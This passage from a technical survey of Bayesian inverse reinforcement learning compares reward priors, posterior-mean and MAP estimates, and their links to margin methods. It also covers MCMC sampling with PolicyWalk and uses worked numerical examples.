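Ramachandran and Amir also suggest a uniform prior without limits for users who don't want to choose R_max. This prior is "improper", meaning its total probability is infinite. An improper prior can be harmless if the data make the posterior's total finite. Here the total stays infinite because the normalised likelihood is the same for (0, 1), (100, 101) and every other pair with the same difference.

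The Gaussian and Laplacian priors have the same intended use but favour different rewards. In the earlier three-state environment, where the demonstrator always goes to state 2, the rewards (0, 1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) give state 2 the same advantage. The Laplacian depends on the sum of absolute values, which is 1 for the first reward and 1.5 for the second, so it favours the first. The Gaussian depends on the sum of squares, which is 1 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so it favours the second. The Laplacian therefore better suits an environment where most rewards are exactly or nearly zero, and it corresponds to Ng and Russell's L1 penalty.

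Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta prior for planning problems, where they expect most states to have low or negative rewards and a few to have high ones. The prior only partly fits this description. It has peaks at both ends of the range, but it allows no negative rewards and is symmetric, so each state has about a 20% chance of a reward in the top tenth of the range and the same chance of one in the bottom tenth. A Beta distribution with more weight at the low end would fit better.

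### The Ising prior and the adventure games

The assumption that rewards are independent across states is often unrealistic. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state records the agent's position and a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether it has a key and whether a door is locked. Once the agent has the treasure, the door no longer matters, so two states that differ only in whether it is locked should have similar rewards.

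To express this, they borrow the Ising model from the physics of magnets:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J · Σ R(s)·R(s′) − H · Σ R(s))

The first sum covers all pairs of neighbouring states, and the second covers all states. J controls how strongly neighbours influence each other and H controls the general level of the rewards. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards.

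If states 1 and 2 of the two-state example are neighbours, with J = −1 and H = 0, the prior gives (1, 1) about 7.4 times the density of (−1, 1). The normalised likelihood after one move from each state favours (−1, 1) by a factor of only 3.1, so (1, 1) still has the higher posterior density. After a second move to state 2 from each state, (−1, 1) has the higher posterior density. The prior also favours large rewards over small ones, since (1, 1) has a higher density than (0, 0), and it is a proper distribution only if the rewards are bounded.

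Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on adventure games, which they generated by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge database. They compared it with uniform and Gaussian priors on games with 10 to 1,000 states, and report that the Ising prior recovered rewards significantly closer to the true ones. This supports using domain knowledge when it is available. But the games had the structure that the prior assumes, and the comparison measured only the distance between rewards, not how well an agent would play with them. They also give no values for J and H, so it is unclear how much tuning the prior needed.

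### Whether a uniform prior is neutral

A uniform prior over rewards can make some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that this happens in some environments when the prior is uniform over all rewards with values between −1 and 1.

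The two-state example has four policies that pick one action per state. Under the uniform prior, "always go to 1" and "always go to 2" are each optimal with probability one half. "Always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only if r1 equals r2, which has probability zero.

Lazzati and Metelli let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and they bound the optimal values and advantages instead of the rewards. An action's advantage is its Q*-value minus the value of the best action. With suitable bounds, a uniform prior over the rewards that satisfy them gives every deterministic policy the same probability of being optimal.

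This prior depends on the environment, so the same person would have a different prior in a different building, and policies that are equally probable in one environment may not be in another. Lazzati and Metelli accept this because they use the prior as a mathematical tool and don't claim that it describes real demonstrators. Treating policies equally is also a substantive assumption. People seldom walk back and forth between two rooms for no reason, and a prior that makes this as likely as going to one room and staying there is not obviously more neutral than the original.

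### Priors on rewards and policies together

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replace the fixed link between reward and behaviour with a second prior. The learner has a prior over rewards and, for each reward, a prior over the policies the demonstrator might follow. The likelihood of a reward is the probability of the observed actions averaged over those policies. In principle, this can handle a demonstrator that makes the same mistake on every visit to a state, because the repeated actions can all come from one mistaken policy.

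Their own implementation uses the normalised Boltzmann policies, with uncertainty only about β, which has a gamma prior, so the learner infers the demonstrator's reliability along with its reward. Suppose the rewards are known to be (0, 1) and β is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The first move has a 75% probability of going to state 2. If it does, the probability that the second move also goes there rises to 83%. If it doesn't, the probability that the second move goes there falls to 51%, because the demonstrator is now almost certainly choosing at random. One odd action therefore makes all the others weaker evidence.

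Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this model on random MDPs and mazes, with 100 runs for each setting. Policies based on the inferred rewards consistently did better than the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Ng and Russell's linear program, Syed and Schapire's game method and the 2007 Bayesian method did not beat the demonstrator on average. The test conditions favoured the new model because the demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, as it assumes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attribute the 2007 method's results to its restrictive prior. Another possible cause is that their version of the method compared rewards by their exponentials without normalising them.

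They also propose a hierarchical model for populations. Each demonstrator has its own reward, drawn from a common distribution that the learner must also infer, so data about one person inform the prior for the next. Researchers are still developing such models, including nonparametric versions that don't fix the number of different rewards in advance, as in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026).

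### Gaussian processes

The Ising prior requires the user to decide which states are neighbours and how similar their rewards should be. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learn this from the demonstrations. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the points are lists of state features, the values are rewards, and the covariance between two states with features x and x′ is

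k(x, x′) = v · exp(−½ · Σ_j λ_j (x_j − x′_j)²)

where v is the overall variance and λ_j is the weight of feature j. If two states differ by 1 in a single feature with weight 1, their rewards have a correlation of about 0.61. If the weight is 0, the correlation is 1, so the feature can't affect the reward. A further prior favours small weights. As in LEARCH, the reward can be a nonlinear function of the features.

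Levine and colleagues look for the most probable rewards and feature weights rather than computing a full posterior. They use the maximum entropy likelihood, in which the value of an action accounts for the demonstrator's future randomness. The Boltzmann model with Q* instead assumes that the demonstrator may err now but will act optimally afterwards. The two models agree in the two-state example because the current move doesn't change which moves are available later.

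Their main test was a 32×32 grid with coloured objects. The reward was positive in squares within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, negative in other squares within three cells of the first colour, and zero elsewhere. No weighted sum of the distances to the objects can express this reward. With 16 or more eight-step example paths, planning with the learned reward worked as well as planning with the true one. This also held on new grids with the objects in different places, and when the researchers added irrelevant colours. Maximum entropy IRL with a weighted sum of features did consistently worse. As in the experiments of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, the demonstrations came from the same model of behaviour that the learner assumed.

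### Rewards that depend on history

These priors are all over rewards that depend only on the current state, or on the state and action. They cannot represent the reward of a person who values arriving at the office only when carrying coffee, unless the state already records the coffee. Topper and colleagues use reward machines for such cases. A reward machine is a finite-state device that reads a label for each location the agent visits, updates its own internal state and outputs a reward. The location and the machine's state together form the state of an ordinary MDP, so the normalised likelihood still applies, provided the data include the locations the demonstrator visited before each action.

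Their prior favours simple machines. Each transition gives zero reward with probability 3/4 and leaves the machine's state unchanged with probability 3/5. They set β to 50 and tested the method on three gridworlds with noisy demonstrators. The learner's average reward matched the demonstrator's on a recharging task (1.0 each) and exceeded it on a coffee delivery task (0.68 compared with 0.55) and on a version with weak and strong coffee (2.0 compared with 1.37).

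Topper and colleagues gave the learner the size of the machine and the possible reward values in advance. They also had to down-weight the likelihood to keep the prior relevant, so they no longer maximised the exact posterior of the model they had specified.

### Advantages over margins

The Bayesian model can use a single state-action pair, whereas Ng and Russell's linear program requires the demonstrator's action in every state and maximum margin planning compares whole routes. As Brown and Niekum note, the pairs can come from disconnected pieces of behaviour, because each pair contributes its own factor to the likelihood.

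Mistakes are also informative in the Bayesian model. If 80 of 100 moves go to state 2 and β is 2, the likelihood is highest where σ(r2 − r1) = 0.8, which is a reward difference of about 1.39. If β is 4, the difference is half as large. The other 20 moves are therefore evidence of how strong the preference is relative to β, whereas a margin method would treat them as errors to outweigh. Margin methods gave a zero reward for the demonstrator that stays in whichever state it starts in. With one observation per state and β = 2, the likelihood for that demonstrator is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and 0.105 at both (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so it favours indifference but doesn't rule out a preference.

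The third advantage is that the posterior measures uncertainty. With a uniform prior, β = 2 and one observed move to state 2 from each state, the posterior probability that state 2 has the higher reward is about 77%. Brown and Niekum use the posterior to bound the policy loss, by calculating the loss under many sampled rewards and taking a high percentile. In the example above, an agent that starts in state 1 and always goes to state 2 loses at most about 0.7 with 95% probability, compared with a worst possible loss of 2.

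A learner that needs more data can ask for another demonstration. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the posterior to choose the starting state from which that demonstration should be most informative.

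## Choosing one answer from the posterior, and its relation to margins

A posterior spreads probability over many rewards, but a planner needs a single one. The usual candidates are the posterior's mean, its median and its highest point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In the two-state example with the normalised likelihood, a uniform prior, β = 2 and one observed move to state 2 from each state, the three are far apart:

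| Estimate | r1 | r2 | r2 − r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Median | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| MAP | −1 | 1 | 2 |

All three favour state 2, although about 23% of the probability lies on rewards that make state 1 the better one. The MAP estimate is the same reward that Ng and Russell's margin program returned.

Ramachandran and Amir choose between estimates by asking what each one minimises. The mean minimises the expected squared distance to the true reward, and the median, taken separately for each state, minimises the expected sum of absolute errors. They advise against the MAP estimate because posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest. Their four-state MDP, where any of three states could be the attraction, is a case in point. (The mean has its own problem there, since an average of three explanations need not resemble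 any of them.)

The MAP estimate can mislead even when the posterior has only one peak, because it depends on how the user parameterises the reward. Behaviour in the two-state example depends only on the gap r2 − r1. The most probable pair of rewards has a gap of 2, but the posterior density of the gap itself peaks at about 0.59. These differ because only one point in the square of possible rewards has a gap of 2, while a line of points has a gap of 0.59.

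### The policy-loss theorem

For apprenticeship learning, what matters is the policy, and here Ramachandran and Amir have a stronger argument for the mean. They define the policy loss of π under a reward R as

L_p(R, π) = ‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖_p

The vector inside the norm lists the value lost in each state. The norm is the sum of these losses for p = 1, the vector's Euclidean length for p = 2, and the largest loss for p = ∞. The goal is to find the policy with the lowest expected loss over the posterior. A direct search would have to compare every policy under every plausible reward. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem shows that the learner can instead average the rewards and plan once for the average.

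The proof rests on the fact that the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. If w(s, π) lists the discounted visits to each state by an agent that starts in s and follows π, then

E[V^π(s, R)] = E[w(s, π)·R] = w(s, π)·E[R]

The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP with reward E[R], so an optimal policy for that MDP has the highest expected value in every state. The loss in state s, V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R), is never negative, and its first term doesn't depend on π. The same policy therefore has the lowest expected loss in every state, and also the lowest expected sum of losses.

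In the two-state example, the mean reward (−0.26, 0.26) leads to the policy of always going to state 2. From state 1, this policy loses 0.10 on average over the posterior, while always going to state 1 loses 0.62.

Ramachandran and Amir also compared the posterior mean with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators either had learned by trial and error, stopping slightly short of an optimal policy, or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was substantially closer to the true reward, and its policy had substantially lower loss. Comparing distances to the true reward partly favors the mean by construction, because margin solutions tend to lie at the limits of the allowed range. In the two-state example, if the true pair were uniformly distributed over the feasible triangle, its expected squared distance would be 0.44 from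 the triangle's mean and 1.33 from (−1, 1). The lower policy loss is therefore better evidence for the Bayesian method.

### Where the theorem fails

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every p, but their proof covers only p = 1. For other norms, the expected loss also depends on whether losses in different states occur together, and the mean reward contains no information about that. The following counterexample is not from any of the papers discussed.

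Suppose that an agent has to make one choice in state A and another in state B. Each action leads to an end state where the agent stays for ever. A and B have no reward of their own and the discount factor is 0.5, so an action is worth exactly the reward of its end state. The learner is unsure whether some event E holds, and gives it a probability of one half. The actions are worth:

| Action | If E holds | If E fails | Average |
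|---|---|---|---|
| a, in state A | 1.02 | −1 | 0.01 |
| a′, in state A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, in state B | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| b′, in state B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Planning for the mean reward gives a policy that takes action a in state A and action b in state B. This policy loses 1 in B if E holds and 1 in A if E fails, with no loss in the other state. Its largest loss is therefore 1 in either case.

Replacing a with a′ gives a policy that loses 1.02 in A and 1 in B if E holds, and nothing if E fails. Its expected largest loss is therefore 0.51, about half that of the mean reward's policy, which is the one the theorem selects. The theorem also fails for p = 2, where the new policy's expected loss is 0.71 and the mean reward's policy's is 1. The mean reward's policy has the lower expected loss only for p = 1, at 1 against 1.01.

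This limitation matters little if the agent starts in one known state or the designer cares about the average over starting states. The loss is then a single number or a weighted sum, and the proof applies. Lazzati and Metelli prove the version with one starting state, and they also allow the learner to face new transition probabilities, a new discount factor and a budget for some cost.

It matters more to a designer who wants to avoid bad outcomes. Bajgar and colleagues allow the learner to choose its policy by conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst outcomes, such as the worst half. For an agent starting in A, the average over the worst half is −1 for a and 0 for a′. A cautious agent would therefore choose a′, even though planning for the mean reward rules it out.

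### Acting in a new environment

The same theorem can be used to choose how to act when the environment changes and the feasible rewards have different optimal policies. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three approaches. A best-case method plans for any reward in the feasible set, on the optimistic assumption that it is the true one. A worst-case method minimises the largest loss possible under any feasible reward, which can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. An average-case method minimises the expected loss under a weighting of the feasible rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli put Bayesian IRL in this group.

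The corridor version of the two-state example shows the difference. Suppose that the agent in state 1 can either stay there for ever or go through the corridor and remain in state 2, and that all pairs in the feasible triangle are equally probable. Staying is better for one eighth of them. A best-case method might happen to use (0.9, 1) and stay. The other two approaches favour leaving:

| Choice | Average loss | Largest loss |
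|---|---|---|
| Leave state 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Stay in state 1 | 0.52 | 1.5 |

The mean reward is the right reward to plan with here, but it may describe the demonstrator's goals poorly. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for it under their own prior. For an optimal demonstrator, the mean reward is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there, up to scale and offset. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, an action's mean reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely action in the same state. In both cases, the learner is rewarded for imitating the demonstrator, regardless of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

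They tested this on a 10×10 grid. In the new environment, each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The learner's policy mostly replayed the demonstrated actions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the mean reward is optimal in the original environment. In the new one, it is best only on average under their prior.

### The case for the most probable reward

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued against using the posterior mean because it averages over all rewards, including infinitely many under which the demonstrator's actions would be suboptimal. These rewards can shift the mean so far that its optimal policy contradicts the demonstrations. The MAP estimate avoids this problem because it is the reward with the highest posterior density, not an average.

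The example is a chain of five states, s1 to s5. Action a1 moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and action a2 always takes it to s1. The discount factor is 0.9 and the true rewards are 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and 0 in between, which makes a1 optimal everywhere. The learner knows the three middle rewards, sees the optimal action in every state, and has to infer R(s1) and R(s5), which lie between 0 and 1. The prior on each is a Gaussian with a variance of 1, centred on the true value.

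The posterior mean makes a2 the better action in s1. With a uniform prior, it makes a2 better in both s1 and s2. The MAP estimate leads to the correct policy under both priors.

An agent that makes the mistake of choosing a2 in s1 stays there forever, which has a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Choosing a1 everywhere has a value of about 2.14, if moves off either end of the chain leave the agent in place.

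The posterior mean lies outside the feasible set because the set is small. Under the same assumption about the ends, a1 is optimal in s1 only if R(s1) is at most about 0.26 times R(s5), which holds in only 13% of the square of possible rewards. The likelihood would have to be much higher in this region than elsewhere to pull the mean into it, and five actions from a demonstrator modelled as fallible do not produce a large enough difference.

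The Gaussian version of the example also favours the MAP estimate, because the prior peaks at the true reward. A MAP learner would have the right answer before seeing any data. Choi and Kim write that the prior mean is also the true reward, but limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 shifts the prior means to about 0.47 for R(s1) and 0.54 for R(s5). The uniform prior does not give the MAP estimate this advantage, so that version is the fairer test.

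### Why both arguments can be right

Ramachandran and Amir minimise the expected loss over the posterior, while Choi and Kim want a reward that reproduces the demonstrations. These aims conflict when the model allows for mistakes. If the demonstrator in the chain is Boltzmann-rational with the assumed β, five actions are weak evidence, and some of them may be errors. Planning with the posterior mean reward would then lose least on average across many chains with rewards drawn from the prior. Choi and Kim's demonstrator was optimal, so the learner should have treated its actions as stronger evidence.

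The problem disappears when β is infinite, because the posterior then lies entirely inside the feasible set. That set is convex, so it also contains the posterior mean, and the demonstrator's policy is optimal for the mean. The chain is therefore as much an argument against underestimating β as against using the mean.

The MAP estimate has no comparable theorem about policy loss, so evidence for its advantage in practice has to come from experiments. The estimate can also disagree with the demonstrations, since a strong enough prior can move the peak of the posterior outside the feasible set.

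### Experiments with both estimates

Choi and Kim compared the estimates on 24×24 and 32×32 grids. They divided each grid into regions and drew one reward weight per region from a Gaussian. Moves failed 30% of the time. Each data set contained ten 50-step trajectories from the demonstrator's policy, and the results were averaged over ten data sets. The table shows the distance between the learned and true weights, and how much value the learned policy lost under the true weights. Both estimates used the same likelihood, with either a uniform prior or the Gaussian that had generated the weights.

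| Prior | Regions | Distance, mean | Distance, MAP | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Uniform | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
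| Gaussian | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim's conclusion that the MAP estimate was "consistently better" on both measures holds only for the Gaussian prior. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings, and its policy lost less value in one of them.

The Gaussian results are surprising, because with the correct prior the posterior mean should have the lower squared error and the lower policy loss on average. But the theory assumes an exact posterior and a correct likelihood. Choi and Kim approximated the mean by sampling, and they used a likelihood for a demonstrator that sometimes makes mistakes, although theirs made none. With ten data sets, the results could also be due to chance.

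The distances with the Gaussian prior probably reveal little about learning. If the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, guessing zero for every weight would give distances of about 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 in the four settings, slightly better than either estimate. Choi and Kim give 0.1 as the variance, which would make these numbers about three times as large. But in two larger settings, with 576 and 1,024 regions, the MAP estimate's distances were 2.40 and 3.17, almost exactly what guessing zero would give if 0.1 were the standard deviation.

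Maximum margin planning came about as close to the true weights as the MAP estimate with the Gaussian prior, but its policies had losses between 8.87 and 16.32, so being close to the true weights didn't guarantee a good policy. Choi and Kim attribute the losses to the small amount of data.

Their second test was a simplified car race with 3,150 states. Features marked the goal, driving off the track, and zero, low or high speed on the track. Steering succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 60% at high speed. The prior for the goal's weight was centred on its true value of 1, and the other priors were centred on 0. For a demonstrator who preferred low speed, both estimates led to the right policy. For one who liked high speed, they did not:

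| | Demonstrator | Mean | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on reaching the goal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Weight on high speed | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Steps to the goal | 20.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Steps at high speed on the track | 12.4 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

Both estimates made speed about three times as attractive as it should have been. The ratio of the speed weight to the goal weight was only slightly higher for the mean, but this kept the car racing around the track longer before it finished. The differences in both step counts were statistically significant.

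Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on grids where 30% of the regions had non-zero rewards. When the demonstrator was optimal, policies from the MAP estimate again lost less value than those from the posterior mean. Both methods assumed β = 1. A hierarchical version, which estimated β and the prior's parameters along with the reward, did significantly better than either, and its estimate of β was much higher than 1. This supports the view that much of the difficulty in these tests came from assuming the demonstrator was less reliable than it was.

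The experiments also included two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One chose at random among all actions whose Q*-values were within ε of the best. The hierarchical method had the lowest policy loss for every ε, and when ε was large, all the learners outperformed the demonstrator. The other demonstrator looked only a few steps ahead, and no learner outperformed it. On 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis, the hierarchical method predicted the drivers' routes best, ahead of Bayesian IRL with a fixed β and maximum entropy IRL.

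### Margin methods as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim's second argument for the MAP estimate is that it unifies the field. Many IRL methods maximise a measure of fit minus a penalty on the reward. Taking the exponential turns the sum into a product, in which the fit becomes a likelihood and the penalty becomes a prior. Choi and Kim generalise the likelihood to

P(D | R) ∝ exp(β · f(D, R))

and prove that, with suitable choices of f and the prior, several earlier methods are MAP estimates.

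| Method | Measure of fit f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm | Demonstrator's value minus the optimal value, under R | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning without its loss term | The same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game method | Smallest lead on any feature of R's optimal policy over the demonstrator | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the action probabilities under R and the observed frequencies | Uniform |
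| Maximum entropy IRL | Logarithm of the trajectories' probability | Uniform |

(Policy matching is a method by Neu and Szepesvári. If the second row uses the square, it needs a minus sign, because squaring removes the one that the difference had.)

The translation of the two margin methods leaves out the margin. The first measure of fit is zero whenever the demonstrator is optimal under R, and negative otherwise. In the two-state example, every pair with r2 ≥ r1 therefore has the same fit. With a uniform prior, all of these pairs are MAP estimates, including the constant rewards, whereas Ng and Russell's algorithm returned (−1, 1). Their algorithm maximises the sum of the demonstrator's leads over a list of rival policies, but Choi and Kim's proof describes it as maximising the lead over the optimal policy. The leads over inferior rivals distinguish one feasible reward from another.

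The second row has a similar problem. Without the loss term, maximum margin planning minimises the best policy's value minus the demonstrator's, plus a penalty on the length of w. If some policy can achieve the demonstrator's feature expectations, neither part can be negative, and both are zero at w = 0, so the MAP estimate is always the zero reward. The original method avoids this by including the loss term.

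The loss term can be put back. For a single map with ordinary slack, let f be

w·μ_E − max_π [w·μ(π) + L(π)]

where μ_E stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations. With a Gaussian prior of variance τ² on each weight, the MAP estimate is then exactly the solution of maximum margin planning with λ = 1/(βτ²). In this reading, a strong penalty on the weights expresses either a firm belief that they are small or little trust in the demonstrations.

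The remaining difficulty is that exp(β·f) may not be a likelihood. If a method drops a normalising constant that varies with the reward, as the 2007 formula does, the result is a penalised fit described in Bayesian terms. Almost any optimisation method can be described in those terms, so the description alone doesn't show that a method's assumptions about the demonstrator make sense.

Maximum entropy IRL passes this test, since its f is the logarithm of a real probability. It also has a genuine connection to margins. With finitely many possible trajectories and deterministic moves, the log-probability of a trajectory worth V is

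β · (V − (1/β) · log Σ exp(β·V′))

where the sum covers the values V′ of all trajectories. As β grows, the best trajectory dominates the sum, and the subtracted term approaches the optimal value V*. What remains in the brackets is V − V*, the fit in the first row of the table.

The normalised Boltzmann likelihood also passes. With a uniform prior, its MAP estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate, provided that both respect the same limits on the reward. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this estimate maximises

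Σ_s Σ_a μ̂(s) · π̂(a|s) · log π_R(a|s)

Here μ̂(s) is the share of observations made in state s, π̂ is the observed frequency of each action there, and π_R is the Boltzmann policy for reward R. The method therefore matches policies, like Neu and Szepesvári's, but uses logarithms instead of squared errors. If some reward reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, it is a solution under both methods. The methods differ when no reward does, because the logarithmic penalty is severe when a model gives an observed action a probability near zero. In tests on a gridworld and a sailing simulator, Ratia and colleagues found that maximum likelihood did better than policy matching and the game method.

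### Ng and Russell's program and the Laplacian prior

Ramachandran and Amir make a related claim about Ng and Russell's linear program for fully known policies. They state that if the demonstrator is optimal, the program is equivalent to finding the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior. The logarithm of this prior has the same form as the program's L1 penalty, with 1/b in place of λ, but they omit a proof of the equivalence for lack of space.

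The two-state example contradicts the claim. With one observed move from each state, the logarithm of their unnormalised posterior is, for r2 ≥ r1,

β(r1 + 3·r2) − (|r1| + |r2|)/b

plus a constant. The program maximises 2(r2 − r1) − λ(|r1| + |r2|). The penalties match, but the first terms do not. The program rewards a low r1, while the posterior rewards a high one, because the Q*-values in the likelihood measure how good the demonstrator's actions are and not how much better they are than the alternatives. The solutions are:

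| Strength of the penalty | Unnormalised posterior | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | (1, 1), if 1/b < β | (−1, 1), if λ < 2 |
| Intermediate | (0, 1), if β < 1/b < 3β | None |
| Strong | (0, 0), if 1/b > 3β | (0, 0), if λ > 2 |

With a weak prior, the supposed equivalent of the margin solution is a constant reward, and no choice of b produces (−1, 1).

Normalising the likelihood brings the two much closer. The logarithm of the posterior becomes

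2·log σ(β(r2 − r1)/2) − (|r1| + |r2|)/b

which depends on the gap in the right way. With β = 2, the MAP estimate is (−1, 1) if 1/b is below about 0.24 and (0, 0) if it is above 1. In between, the best gap shrinks gradually. At 1/b = 0.5, for example, it is about 1.10, and any pair with that gap and r1 ≤ 0 ≤ r2 is a solution. The linear program has no such transition and jumps from one extreme to the other at λ = 2.

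The two agree exactly only in a limit. When β is close to zero, log σ(x) is approximately −log 2 + x/2, so the log-posterior is approximately a constant plus

(β/2)(r2 − r1) − (|r1| + |r2|)/b

This is Ng and Russell's objective multiplied by β/4, with λ = 4/(βb). Their program is therefore a MAP estimate for a demonstrator who acts almost at random, whereas the claim assumes an optimal one. In that limit the posterior is nearly flat, so the MAP estimate is hardly more probable than any other point.

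With more than two actions, the same approximation compares the demonstrator's action with the average of all actions instead of the best alternative. The lecture slides from Brown University present the program in this form, summing the gaps between the demonstrator's action and each of the others. The prior must also exclude rewards outside the feasible set, because the program excludes them.

### Limits in which margins and posteriors agree

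For a demonstrator who rarely errs, the Boltzmann likelihood leads to a different margin criterion. Suppose that some reward makes every observed action strictly better than its alternatives. When β is large, the negative log-likelihood is approximately the sum of

exp(−β × lead)

over all observations and alternative actions, where the lead is the difference in Q*-values. The smallest lead dominates this sum. With a uniform prior over bounded rewards, the MAP estimate therefore approaches the reward that maximises the smallest lead. Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program applies the same principle to whole policies. A nearly random demonstrator thus corresponds to adding up the leads, and a nearly perfect one to maximising the smallest.

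The posterior need not concentrate around the MAP estimate as β grows. In the two-state example, the MAP estimate is (−1, 1) for every positive β, but as β tends to infinity, the posterior becomes uniform over the feasible triangle, whose mean is (−1/3, 1/3). Reporting only the MAP estimate would hide this uncertainty completely.

More data at a fixed β have the opposite effect. If the demonstrator goes to state 2 every time, the whole posterior moves towards the margin solution. With β = 2 and a uniform prior, the mean changes as follows:

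| Observations per state | Mean of r2 − r1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.92 |

The posterior concentrates on (−1, 1) because, under the model, the demonstrator makes mistakes but makes fewer of them when the gap is larger. Each further move without a mistake is evidence for the largest gap that the limits allow. Even under (−1, 1), a demonstrator with β = 2 would go to state 1 about 12% of the time, so the probability of 200 moves in a row to state 2 would be about one in 100 billion. The posterior still puts almost all of its probability on (−1, 1), because every other reward in the allowed range makes the data even less likely. If the demonstrator is optimal and its rewards are (0.9, 1), the margin method and the Bayesian method both wrongly infer (−1, 1).

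## Computing the posterior

The two-state example has only two unknown rewards, so a computer can evaluate the posterior on a fine grid of reward pairs and add up the results. This becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With 20 possible values for each reward, ten states give about ten trillion grid points.

Evaluating each point also takes a lot of computation. The likelihood of a reward depends on its Q*-values, and the learner has to solve the MDP to find them. Policy iteration, a standard method, computes the values of the current policy, switches every state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Computing the values means solving N linear equations for N states, which takes on the order of N³ operations, or a billion for 1,000 states. Ng and Russell's linear program needs this calculation only once.

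Ramachandran and Amir replace the grid sum with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of the reward space in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean. Each step uses only the ratio of two rewards' posterior densities, so the learner doesn't have to compute P(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule.

### PolicyWalk

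Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ and remembers the optimal policy π for its current position R. It starts from a random grid point, solves the MDP there, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring grid point R̃ at random, where one state's reward is δ higher or lower.
2. Compute Q^π(s, a) under R̃ for every state and action.
3. If some action now beats the one that π takes, run policy iteration under R̃, starting from π, to get a new policy π̃. Otherwise, π is still optimal.
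4. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)), and adopt its policy. Otherwise, stay at R.

The acceptance rule in step 4 makes the walk visit each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. If R̃ is twice as probable as R, the walk accepts every proposed move from R to R̃ but only half of those from R̃ to R, so in the long run it spends twice as long at R̃ as at R.

Steps 2 and 3 avoid most of the planning. For a fixed policy, values are weighted sums of the rewards, so raising one state's reward by δ raises each value by δ times the discounted visits to that state. The algorithm solves no new equations until the policy changes. The new policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, and a few rounds of policy iteration find it. Step 2 also supplies the Q-values of all the actions, so normalising the likelihood takes almost no extra computation.

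In the two-state example, take δ = 0.1, β = 2, a uniform prior and one observed move to state 2 from each state. At (0, 1), always going to state 2 is optimal. A proposal of (0.1, 1) keeps that policy optimal and lowers the normalised likelihood from 0.534 to 0.505, so the acceptance probability is 0.95. At (0.5, 0.5), a proposal of (0.6, 0.5) fails the check in step 3, so policy iteration switches both states to "go to 1". The acceptance probability is then 0.90.

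The small steps that reduce planning computation also make the walk slow to explore. A random walk needs about the square of the distance in steps, so a single reward takes around 400 of its own moves to cross the range from −1 to 1, and only one move in N changes a given state's reward. Successive samples are therefore very similar. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found in exploratory tests that an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which uses the same kind of acceptance rule without the grid walk, was good enough, and that the starting point mattered most. They started their version of the 2007 method from the solution of Ng and Russell's linear program. The sampler for their own model proposes a completely new reward from the prior each time. This avoids small steps but loses the warm start for planning, and few proposals will be accepted if the data have narrowed the posterior a lot.

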